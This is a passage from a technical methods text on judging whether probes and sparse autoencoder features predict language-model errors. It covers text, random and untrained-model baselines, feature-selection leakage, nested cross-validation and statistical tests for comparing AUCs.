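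| Full activations | 80.0 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| 100 selected features | 79.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| 20 selected features | 75.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| 20 random features | 47.8 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| First principal component | 38.2 | 38.4 | 39.8 |

A probe on the full activations did best in all eight models tested, and a classifier using 100 SAE features scored one to four percentage points lower. If a probe does at least as well as the features, prediction does not require the SAE, but both classifiers could be detecting the same word in the prompt, as in GPT-2 small.

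### The k best neurons or principal components

A short list of SAE features may predict errors no better than a short list of other units would. To test this, a researcher keeps the ranking rule and the list length $k$ the same and replaces the SAE's dictionary with neurons, residual stream coordinates or principal components.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on 35 yes/no classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or a text's language. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best residual stream coordinates reached an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. This baseline is fairly easy to beat because the coordinates are an arbitrary choice of axes, and neurons would be a fairer one.

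Karvonen and colleagues also built a baseline that treats each principal component of 200 million activations as a feature. The full set reconstructs the activations perfectly, but almost every component is active on every token, so the description is not sparse.

Ranking principal components by variance understates how well they can predict errors. In Delisle and Tan's models, the first component dominated the variance, but a classifier trained on it did little better than guessing. Removing it from the full activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A fair baseline therefore ranks components the same way as SAE features, by how well they separate failures from successes.

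Rathmayr and colleagues also tried a larger set, the first 512 components. A probe on these had a test AUC of 0.879–0.894, close to that of the tuned probe on all the dimensions, and a probe on 256 components did nearly as well. The signal therefore fits into a modest number of dense directions. But a list of 256 unnamed directions is impractical to read, so this result doesn't weaken the case for SAEs at $k=20$.

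### Random features, random dictionaries and untrained models

An SAE for Gemma-2-2B can have 73,728 features, while the residual stream has only 2,304 coordinates. Features might therefore predict errors better than coordinates just because there are more of them to choose from.

In Delisle and Tan's experiment, 20 features drawn at random from the trained dictionary gave an accuracy of 45–48%, compared with 74–80% for 20 selected ones. The gap shows that the selection step found relevant features. It doesn't show that training the SAE created them, because the same selection step might also find useful features in a random dictionary.

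*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests random dictionaries directly by freezing parts of the SAE at their random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions never change, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random direction in the activations, and only its activation threshold and the decoder learn.

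On the *SAEBench* tasks, with $k=1$ and about 225 active features per token, a fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder both reached an accuracy of 0.70. The frozen encoder reached 0.65, and guessing gives 0.50. Across all settings, the trained SAEs were ahead by 0.001 to 0.07.

Dictionary size helps explain why random directions do so well. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 0.02. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to the fixed direction would have a cosine of about 0.09. This overlap persists on new data, unlike a chance correlation with the training labels.

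The frozen encoder is the strictest of these tests because a classifier receives only the encoder's output. Its result of 0.65 matches the value Karvonen and colleagues report for raw coordinates at the same layer. The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting value, which is about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions.

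Frozen SAEs also produced features with convincing names. The soft-frozen SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, and about 30% of features from the SAE with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that the SAE found a unit that the model uses. The paper uses these results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not to judge the method itself. Its classification tasks covered topics, languages and sentiment, so the gap between frozen and trained SAEs could be larger or smaller for error labels.

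A dictionary can also be built from the model's learned weights, without any training on activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds one entirely from the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final residual stream vector into a score for each token. In tests with small feature sets on Gemma 3-4B, this single dictionary matched SAEs that Google had trained separately for each layer, at layers above a certain depth. If it predicted errors as well as an SAE did, the SAE's training would add nothing to the prediction, though the model's own training still might.

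Comparison with an untrained model tests whether a result depends on what the trained model learned. The untrained model has the same architecture but random weights, and its activations still depend on the input text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on versions of the Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models.

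For error prediction, this baseline trains a classifier on an untrained copy's activations to predict the trained model's errors on the same prompts. Any AUC above 0.5 must then come from information in the prompts. For example, a classifier could very likely still detect the word "keys" from the activations of an untrained copy of GPT-2 small.

### The words of the prompt

Text-only predictors are cheaper and test the same idea. On GPT-2 small, a search for "keys" matched the top SAE feature. For prompts with more variety, the usual choices are length, TF-IDF and text embeddings. TF-IDF gives each word in a prompt the weight

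$$\text{count in the prompt}\times\log\frac{\text{number of prompts}}{\text{number of prompts that contain the word}},$$

so words that appear everywhere count for little. Lugoloobi and colleagues reduced words to their dictionary forms, dropped very common ones, and fitted a logistic regression to the weights with the same tuning as for the probe.

The probes usually beat the TF-IDF baseline comfortably on mathematics, but the two were closer on programming. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe's AUC was 0.91 and TF-IDF's was 0.86. The model solved about 14% of the 341 test problems, so this comparison rests on roughly 48 successes.

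*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways a question can reveal whether the model's answer was marked correct. One is the question's subject. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B got either nearly all or nearly none right in many subjects. Another is the question's format, since a guess is right half the time with two options and almost never with an open question. The answer key can also be incomplete. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

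Suppose half the questions are about history and half about science, and a model gets 80% of the history questions wrong but 20% of the science ones. A predictor that flags every history question has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Its AUC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80, without any information about which history questions the model can answer.

Seo and colleagues propose to subtract this part. If $s_Q$ is the information about the question, $s_M$ the information about the model, $\phi$ the classifier and $\mathcal{A}$ its score, they estimate

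$$\mathcal{A}(\phi(s_M)) \approx \mathcal{A}(\phi(s_Q, s_M)) - \mathcal{A}(\phi(s_Q)).$$

Comparing AUCs within each subject is more informative than subtracting the baseline's AUC from the probe's, provided that someone has thought of the right grouping. In this example, a probe with an AUC of 0.88 beats the baseline by only 0.08, which makes it look weak. Of all pairs of one failure and one success, 64% have a history failure and a science success, 4% have the reverse, and 32% have two questions on the same subject. If the probe ranks every history question above every science question, its AUC within a subject must be (0.88 − 0.64)/0.32 = 0.75.

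Embeddings from another company's model are a stronger test, because they also carry some knowledge about the subject, such as how obscure a person is. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared a logistic regression on OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional embeddings of the question with a direction in the tested model's activations, read at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The direction was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model got right and those it got wrong. A further baseline was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%.

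The two classifiers were trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and everything was tested on TriviaQA and five other datasets. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Question embedding | Stated confidence | Direction in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
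| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA itself, the embedding scored about 0.05 higher than the activations for five of the six models. The activations scored higher only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B (0.826 to 0.759). Anyone deploying a predictor on questions like the training ones would have had little reason to use the smaller models' activations.

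The ranking reversed on new kinds of questions. Excluding GSM8K, where no method worked well, the direction beat both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the other two, the embedding did better for Qwen 2.5 7B on medals, and stated confidence did better for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, scoring 0.913 against the direction's 0.835.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own competence that the question's text doesn't provide. The result supports them, but they used a difference of means on the activations and a logistic regression on the text embeddings, so the classifier changed along with the input. A difference of means fits the quirks of the training questions less closely than a logistic regression, which could explain both its lower score on TriviaQA and its better transfer. Computing a difference of means on the embeddings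 too would separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the input.

The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some of them reflected dataset-specific cues. Any result that beats the text baselines is also provisional, because a better text model might match it.

### Another model's activations

A probe that beats every text baseline may still detect only how difficult the question is. Any capable model might represent difficulty, including one that would answer the question correctly.

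Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict problems' difficulty ratings. They scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The best correlation was 0.88 for competition problems, whose ratings were based on human results, but only 0.58 for school-level problems, whose ratings were based on language models' results.

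Those labels came from different problems, but Lugoloobi and colleagues later compared both kinds of label on the same problems. The correlations were 0.83–0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40–0.64 for the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, part of the gap may be noise, since a success rate based on five answers can take only six values. Noise is a less likely explanation for the two Qwen mathematics models, which had 50 answers per question and reached only 0.64. The activations apparently represent what people find hard more clearly than what the model will get wrong.

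The probe's predictions contain information specific to GPT-OSS-20B. At every level of reasoning effort, they ranked the model's failures better than the human ratings did.

Rathmayr and colleagues probed a separate "observer" model instead of the models that made the errors. Six language models wrote the responses. The observer then read the documents, the question and the finished response, without generating anything, and the probe used the average of the observer's activations over the response. With four different observers, the AUC was 0.879–0.894. Leaving all the responses from one of the six models out of the training data changed the AUC by at most about 0.02.

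That signal cannot be self-knowledge, because the observer did not write the response. It resembles what a reviewer picks up by checking a text against its sources. Some of it may come from recognising the writer's style, which would help because GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%. When each writer's responses were scored separately, the best observer's AUC averaged 0.857, compared with 0.894 for all the responses together. Length alone had an AUC of 0.664, but the probe still had an AUC of 0.881 when only responses of similar length were compared.

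When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the observers directly whether a response contained unsupported claims, the observers did much worse than the probe, with AUCs of 0.418–0.728. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labels, while the observers had only one untuned prompt.

These results do not settle whether probes that run before the answer detect self-knowledge, because the observer had access to the finished response. Rathmayr and colleagues also did not train a probe on the writers' own activations, so it is unknown how much access to them would help. A direct test would record two models' activations on the same questions before either model answers, then predict the first model's errors from its own activations and, separately, from the second model's. If both predictions were equally accurate, the signal would be about the question.

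Some benchmarks don't test self-knowledge at all, because their labels don't depend on what the model knows. Seo and colleagues give the example of SelfAware, which labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model.

### The model's own output

Even a signal that is specific to the model may already be visible in its output. The simplest baseline is the probability of the most likely answer. Another is the entropy of the output distribution,

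$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four options, the entropy is 1.36 bits. With 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 it is 1.88 bits. For longer answers, researchers average the log probabilities of the tokens or sample several answers and measure how often they agree.

Delisle and Tan trained linear regressions on activations from the middle layers of eight models to predict the entropy of the next token. On new text, the regressions explained 62–76% of the variance in entropy. An error probe could therefore get much of its AUC from an early estimate of the model's uncertainty, which can be computed from the output without a probe.

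To test whether activations help predict errors beyond what the output provides, a researcher trains one classifier on the answer probability and entropy, and another on those two numbers plus the activations. Only the second classifier's improvement over the first on held-out questions counts as a contribution from the activations. Stated confidence is a poor substitute for this baseline because it may not match the model's probabilities. *No Answer Needed* has no token-probability baseline, so its results don't show that the activations add any information beyond the output.

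The labels must also describe answers that the model itself gave. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used benchmarks that supply a true and a false answer to each question. Linear probes on these answers reached AUCs of 0.904–1.000, while methods that sample the model's own answers never exceeded 0.541.

The sampling methods could not separate true answers from false ones in this set-up. Their score depends only on the question, and each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. The two classes therefore get the same scores apart from sampling noise, so the AUC must be close to 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this and attributes the result to the evaluation, not to a weakness of the methods.

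If a probe predicts errors better than the model's output does, it is most useful for detecting errors the model makes with high confidence. For free-form answers, though, a probe can also outperform the output baseline because the baseline is badly built. A model may put nearly all its probability on one answer but split it between several wordings, which raises the entropy even though the wordings mean the same thing.

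### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Without a weight penalty, a linear probe on GPT-2 small can usually fit even random labels for its training prompts, so its training score is not evidence that the activations predict the model's errors.

Shuffling the labels checks whether information about the test labels is leaking into the training. The researcher randomly reassigns the error labels among the questions and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of features, layer and penalty. The average test AUC over many shuffles should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher average means there is a leak.

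The spread of the results is useful too. If $n_1$ is the number of failures and $n_0$ the number of successes, a predictor with no signal has an AUC with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

For 61 failures and 239 successes this is 0.041, so about 95% of single shuffles should fall between 0.42 and 0.58.

The researcher can also shuffle the GPT-2 small labels separately among prompts with and without the word "keys". Each group then keeps its failure rate, but the labels lose any other relationship to the prompts. A good classifier would still reach an AUC of about 0.84 on the shuffled labels, so only a higher score on the original labels is evidence of a signal beyond the presence of "keys".

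*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to address a related problem. Probes could identify a word's part of speech from a model's activations, but they might have done so by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

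The random-label baseline has to assign its labels to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as words. Random labels for whole questions would not work with a split by question, because every classifier would score about 0.5 on the test set, however much it had memorised. In the GPT-2 small prompts, the labels could depend on the object, with "the ball" and "the gift" counting as failures and "a book" as a success.

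If a probe easily learns the arbitrary labels in a control task, it could also have learned each object's real failure rate, and its AUC on the real task might mostly reflect those rates. A low control score makes that less likely. Neither shuffled labels nor control tasks show whether a real signal comes from the prompt, the output or the model's internal processing, so the other baselines are still needed.

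| Baseline | Explanation tested | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned linear probe on raw activations | Predicting errors does not require an SAE | Both classifiers may use the same superficial cue |
| Small neural network on raw activations | The SAE helps only because it is nonlinear | The network may fail for lack of training data |
| $k$ best neurons or principal components | Any short list would predict as well | The result depends on the ranking rule, and a larger dictionary offers more candidates |
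| Random features from the trained SAE | The selection step found nothing relevant | A random dictionary may also contain useful features |
| Random or frozen dictionary | Training the SAE added nothing | Known results are for topics and sentiment, not errors |
| Untrained model | The signal is in the prompt, not in what the model learned | The trained model may only represent the same cue more clearly |
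| Word search, length, TF-IDF or outside embedding | The prompt alone gives the error away | A stronger text model might do better |
| Another model's activations | The signal is about the question or the finished answer, not self-knowledge | The models may share knowledge and weaknesses |
| Answer probability and entropy | The internals add nothing to the output | Different wordings can distort the scores for free-form answers |
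| Shuffled labels | The score comes from chance or leakage | A real signal may still be a superficial one |
| Control task | The probe memorised labels for recurring words or objects | The researcher has to guess what it might have memorised |

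## Errors from feature selection and small samples

A feature set can beat every baseline on the test prompts and still have no advantage on new ones. With 24,576 features and only 61 failures, some features will match the failures by chance. These matches raise the test score if the test prompts influence the researcher's choice of which features to keep or which result to report.

### Ranking the features on all the data

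Selection leakage usually occurs when a researcher ranks the features once on all the labelled prompts, keeps the top $k$, and cross-validates only the classifier. The test labels then affect which features the classifier receives. This is easy to miss because the classifier never trains on the prompts used to test it.

The classic demonstration comes from cancer research, where a study may measure thousands of genes in only a few dozen tissue samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, used 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes. When they chose the genes using all the samples, a classifier with three genes had an error rate of 6.5%. When they chose the genes again within each training fold, the error rate was about 15%, even when the classifier used a few more genes.

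They then shuffled the labels, so that no gene could carry real information about them. Choosing genes using all the samples still gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. Choosing genes using only the training folds gave an error of 40–45%, as expected for a useless classifier.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, studied data of nearly the same shape as the GPT-2 small experiment. They had 22,277 measurements of gene activity from the blood of each of 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The table gives the AUC of a penalised logistic regression when they ranked the measurements using all 59 people and when they ranked them using only the people in each training fold.

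| Ranking rule | Measurements kept | Ranked on everyone | Ranked inside training folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between patients and controls (t-statistic) | 50 | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| Difference between patients and controls (t-statistic) | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.797 |
| Variance | 50 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Variance | 1,000 | 0.485 | 0.483 |

Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that a ranking leaks the labels only if it uses them. This is right, because a ranking made without the labels cannot leak them. The same reasoning covers the training of the SAE, and filters such as the one Nourbakhsh and colleagues used to drop features that were active on too few prompts. The variance rows, however, are weak evidence for the principle. With 1,000 measurements ranked by variance, the penalty shrank every weight to zero, and a classifier whose weights are all zero scores about 0.5 however the researcher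 chose its inputs.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that selecting features on all the data usually made a negligible difference across 2,047 ordinary tabular datasets. But the median dataset had 18 columns and about 1,900 rows. In 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, the average inflation was 0.018. The GPT-2 small experiment has 82 features for every prompt, so the finding doesn't apply to it. Standardising the inputs on all the data, a much more common mistake, changed the AUC by less than 0.005.

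### What pure noise can score

A short calculation shows how large the effect could be with 61 failures, 239 successes and 24,576 features that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose that every feature is independent and follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Its true Cohen's $d$ is 0, but the observed $d$ varies by chance with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{61}+\tfrac{1}{239}} \approx 0.143.$$

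The largest in magnitude of 24,576 such values should be near the level that one in 24,576 exceeds by chance. For a normal distribution, that level is 4.10 standard errors, so the best feature should have $|d| \approx 4.10 \times 0.143 \approx 0.59$.

When two groups have normal distributions with equal spread, a gap of $d$ gives an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here the AUC is $\Phi(0.42) \approx 0.66$. As a check, the AUC of a useless predictor has a standard deviation of 0.041 with these counts, and 4.10 standard deviations above 0.5 is 0.67.

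Twenty such features do much better together. The 20th largest $|d|$ lies about 3.35 standard errors from zero, and the squared distance of the top 20, in standard errors, averages about 13.1. For independent features the squared gaps add up, so the combined gap $D$ satisfies

$$D^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{20} d_j^2 \approx 20 \times 13.1 \times 0.143^2 \approx 5.4, \qquad D \approx 2.32, \qquad \text{AUC} \approx \Phi(2.32/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.95.$$

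Cross-validating the classifier hardly helps, because the researcher selected each feature for its large gap in the full data, and the gaps in the training and test folds must average out to that gap. A feature that looks unusually good in training therefore looks somewhat worse in testing. Allowing for this lowers the expected AUC to about 0.93, still far above the 0.5 expected on new prompts. Ranking the features again inside each training fold would bring the expected AUC down to 0.5.

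### Why SAE features behave differently

By the same calculation, 100 independent noise features would score close to 1, but the top 100 features in GPT-2 small scored 0.927. Real SAE features therefore don't behave like independent Gaussian noise. Their $d$ values are also more concentrated near zero. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that about 96% were between −0.2 and 0.2, compared with about 84% expected for Gaussian noise.

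One reason is that most features are inactive on most prompts. Suppose a feature is active on just four of the 300 prompts, always at the same strength, and all four happen to be failures. Its $d$ is about 0.59, the same as the best Gaussian noise feature. But it doesn't separate the other 57 failures from the successes, so its AUC is only $0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{4}{61} \approx 0.53$. Four prompts chosen at random will all be failures about once in 630 tries. A dictionary with several thousand features this rare would probably contain a few such flukes, and a ranking by $|d|$ would place them high.

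Features also overlap. If 20 of these rare features are all active on the same four failures, the set still has an AUC of 0.53. If each is active on four failures chosen independently at random, together they cover about 74% of the failures and the AUC is about 0.87. Real features are probably closer to the first case, because the prompts combine a small number of templates, names, places and objects, and many features respond to the same word. There are therefore far fewer than 24,576 independent chances for a feature to match the failures by luck. This makes the Gaussian figure of 0.95 a warning about the procedure but a poor estimate of the bias in any particular SAE study.

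### The ranking in the GPT-2 small experiment

Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their inputs as a "fixed" feature set ranked by $|d|$ and label their table of top features "Full Corpus", so they appear to have included the test prompts when ranking features. Their released code should show whether they repeated the ranking inside each fold.

Leakage has little effect on the very top of the list. The first ten features have a $d$ between 2.66 and 2.93, far above anything in the noise calculation. Without the test prompts, the ranking would almost certainly still begin with features that respond to "keys". Chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the top 100, since 105 features had a $|d|$ above 0.8. Similarly, when Ambroise and McLachlan dropped six colon samples with doubtful labels, the selection bias nearly disappeared because almost any set of genes could classify the remaining samples.

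Features are more likely to match the 19 failures without "keys" by chance. On the 255 prompts without that word, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.24, so Gaussian noise alone would give about 20 features with a $|d|$ above 0.8. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found 31, but only five passed their significance test, so many of the rest may be due to chance. A ranking on all 300 prompts could favour features that respond to "keys" and also happen to match some of these 19 failures.

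Any such bias would raise the scores of the sets with 20 to 100 features. It would not affect the classifier on all 24,576 features or the linear probe on the raw activations, because neither involves choosing inputs based on labels. The small sets didn't beat the probe even with this advantage, so the bias doesn't undermine the finding that the SAE adds no predictive power. The claim that 100 features are enough to match the probe is less secure. Anyone could check it by using the released activation matrix to rank the features again inside each fold.

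### Reporting the best of many scores

A researcher who ranks features using only the training folds can still inflate the result by trying many settings and reporting only the best test score. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes this bias from the one Ambroise and McLachlan described, and calls this one less severe.

Suppose a study covers 12 layers, three dictionary widths and six values of $k$, so it tests 216 feature sets but only 12 linear probes, one for each layer. Suppose every classifier has the same true AUC, each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.023, and any two measured AUCs have a correlation of 0.9 because they come from the same prompts. On average, the highest measured AUC will be about 0.012 above the true AUC for the probes and about 0.020 above it for the feature sets. The best feature set will therefore appear about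 0.008 better than the best probe only because the study tried more feature sets. If the correlation were zero, the gap would be about 0.026.

Roth measured this kind of inflation on real data. Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score, rather than one at random, raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. With five configurations, the gain was 0.022. Part of the gain is genuine, because some configurations are better than others. The gain was still 0.039 with 10,000 rows, where the scores contain little noise.

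Random seeds give a cleaner measure of selection bias, since no seed is truly better than another. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.084 to the AUC with 200 rows, 0.060 with 500 and only 0.005 with 10,000. An experiment with 300 prompts is small enough for this bias to matter.

### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to choose features or methods on one set of prompts and score them on another. Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods by validation score and reported the test score. With only a few hundred prompts, a single split leaves too few failures for either step, and nested cross-validation makes better use of the failures available.

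The pseudocode for the comparison already has this structure. The inner loop ranks the features and picks the best setting, and the outer loop scores only that setting, on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The setting's inner-loop score is inflated because it is the highest of many, but it is used only to choose the setting and isn't included in the reported AUC.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of model fits in nested cross-validation as $K_o(K_i m + 1)$, for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $m$ settings. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 216 settings require 5,405 fits. Each fit is a small logistic regression, so the total computation is modest.

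The selected layer or value of $k$ may well differ between outer folds. With 61 failures, each inner validation fold contains only about ten, so the inner loop will often miss the best setting. This lowers the procedure's true performance, and the outer score includes that loss.

Nested cross-validation can't protect against a researcher who reads the outer scores, changes the ranking rule and runs everything again, because the outer folds have then become part of the search. Baygin and colleagues would reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development. Such data are easy to get when prompts are built from templates, because the generator can produce another 300 once every choice is final.

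### The standard error of one AUC

Even a clean AUC depends on which prompts happened to be in the sample. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* gives a formula for this uncertainty, usually called the Hanley–McNeil formula after its authors. For an AUC of $A$ with $n_1$ failures and $n_0$ successes,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

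$Q_1$ is the chance that two random failures both outrank one random success, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random failure outranks two random successes. The simple formulas for both assume a particular shape for the score distributions, though Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave similar results.

For the GPT-2 small probe, $A = 0.929$, $Q_1 \approx 0.867$ and $Q_2 \approx 0.895$. The three terms in the numerator are then about 0.07, 0.26 and 7.56, and dividing their sum by 14,579 pairs gives

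$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{7.89/14{,}579} \approx 0.023.$$

A standard error of about 0.023 gives a 95% interval from about 0.88 to 0.97. The "keys" prompts give the scores an unusual distribution, but a rough calculation that treats those prompts separately produces about the same standard error.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the third term, which reflects the small number of failures. Doubling the successes to 478 would barely change the standard error, while doubling the failures to 122 would cut it to 0.017. A researcher who can add more prompts should look for ones the model gets wrong.

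The standard error applies to new prompts of the same kind. Baygin and colleagues stress that the independent unit has to match the intended use. To claim that a predictor works for unseen objects, the researcher would have to hold out whole objects, and this experiment has only eight.

### Comparing two predictors on the same prompts

The probe and the top 100 features both have a standard error of about 0.023. If they had scored separate samples, the difference between their AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.033. But they scored the same prompts, so a lucky sample raises both AUCs. If $r$ is the correlation between the two AUCs,

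$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses the correlation between two areas estimated from the same cases to reduce the standard error of their difference. With $r = 0.9$, the standard error falls from 0.033 to about 0.010. An unpaired test could therefore miss a difference that a paired test on the same data would detect.

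The usual paired test comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. For each failure $i$, let $a_i$ be the share of successes that the first predictor ranks below it, minus the same share for the second predictor. For each success $j$, let $b_j$ be the corresponding difference in the share of failures ranked above it. The average of the $a_i$ is the difference in AUC, and its variance is approximately

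$$\frac{s_a^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_b^2}{n_0},$$

where $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are the sample variances of the two sets of differences. If both predictors place the "keys" failures above nearly all the successes, the $a_i$ for those prompts are close to zero. The 19 other failures then supply most of the evidence about which predictor is better.

The paired bootstrap described earlier serves the same purpose, as long as it resamples the finished predictions. If it instead resamples the prompts and then runs the whole cross-validation, copies of one prompt can end up in both the training and test folds. Roth tried this second method, and probably because of the duplicates, its nominal 95% intervals contained the AUC from a large held-out sample only 67% of the time for logistic regression and 22% for decision trees.

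Neither paired method, applied to finished predictions, includes the variation that would come from training both classifiers on a different set of prompts.

### The spread over folds

Many papers report the standard deviation over folds after a "±" sign. This measures how much the scores vary between folds, but readers can easily mistake it for the uncertainty of the average. Dividing it by the square root of the number of folds doesn't correctly estimate that uncertainty either, because the folds share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent.

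Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction for repeated random splits. Suppose there are $J$ scores, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is $\sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)/J\big)$, while the sample variance $S^2$ estimates only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The ratio of the two is $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$. As $\rho$ is hard to estimate, they approximate it by the share of the data in the test set, which gives

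$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) \approx \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2.$$

For five folds, the sum in brackets is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the corrected standard error is 1.5 times the uncorrected one. Repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times would cut the uncorrected standard error to $0.14S$, but the corrected one would stay above $0.5S$ because repeats average over more random splits without adding any prompts.

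In GPT-2 small, the probe's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.023 across the five folds, which matches the Hanley–McNeil standard error only by coincidence. Dividing it by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 0.010, less than half the Hanley–McNeil figure, and the corrected value is still only 0.015. Five scores are too few to estimate a spread well. With about 12 failures in each test fold, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an expected spread of about 0.053, so these folds seem to have been unusually alike.

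Roth found that nominal 95% intervals based on the usual calculation contained the true value only 55% of the time, averaged over three algorithms. In a separate run with logistic regression, the Nadeau and Bengio correction raised coverage to 76%. A cruder method, which uses the standard deviation over folds without dividing it, gave 87%, the closest to 95% of the six methods tested.

### No detectable difference, and no difference that matters

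A paired test may find no significant difference between a probe and a feature set only because the sample is small. Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared a classifier using 1,000 gene measurements (AUC 0.844) with one using 50 (AUC 0.811). The difference of 0.033 was not significant, and they describe the small panel as matching the large one, but the 95% interval for the difference was −0.065 to 0.130. Their one-sided limit on the loss in AUC was 0.113, above both margins they had set (0.05 and 0.10).

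To support a claim that two predictors are equivalent, the researcher first has to set the smallest difference that would matter, called the equivalence margin, $\delta$. This choice should be based on the intended use and made before anyone sees the results. The predictors count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

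Often the claim is only that a readable list of features does not do much worse than the probe. This calls for a non-inferiority test, which needs only a limit on how much worse the features may do. The researcher might accept a loss of 0.02 in exchange for named features.

In GPT-2 small, the probe's AUC was 0.002 higher than that of the top 100 features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report the correlation between the two AUCs, so the table shows the interval for this difference at several possible correlations.

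| Correlation between the AUCs | Standard error of the difference | 90% interval for the probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | −0.052 to 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | −0.036 to 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.015 | −0.022 to 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | −0.015 to 0.019 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the two would be equivalent at a margin of 0.02, ignoring any selection leakage. None of the rows supports equivalence at 0.01. If the true difference were zero and the correlation 0.9, an experiment would need about 570 failures, or roughly 2,800 prompts at the same failure rate, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence at 0.01.

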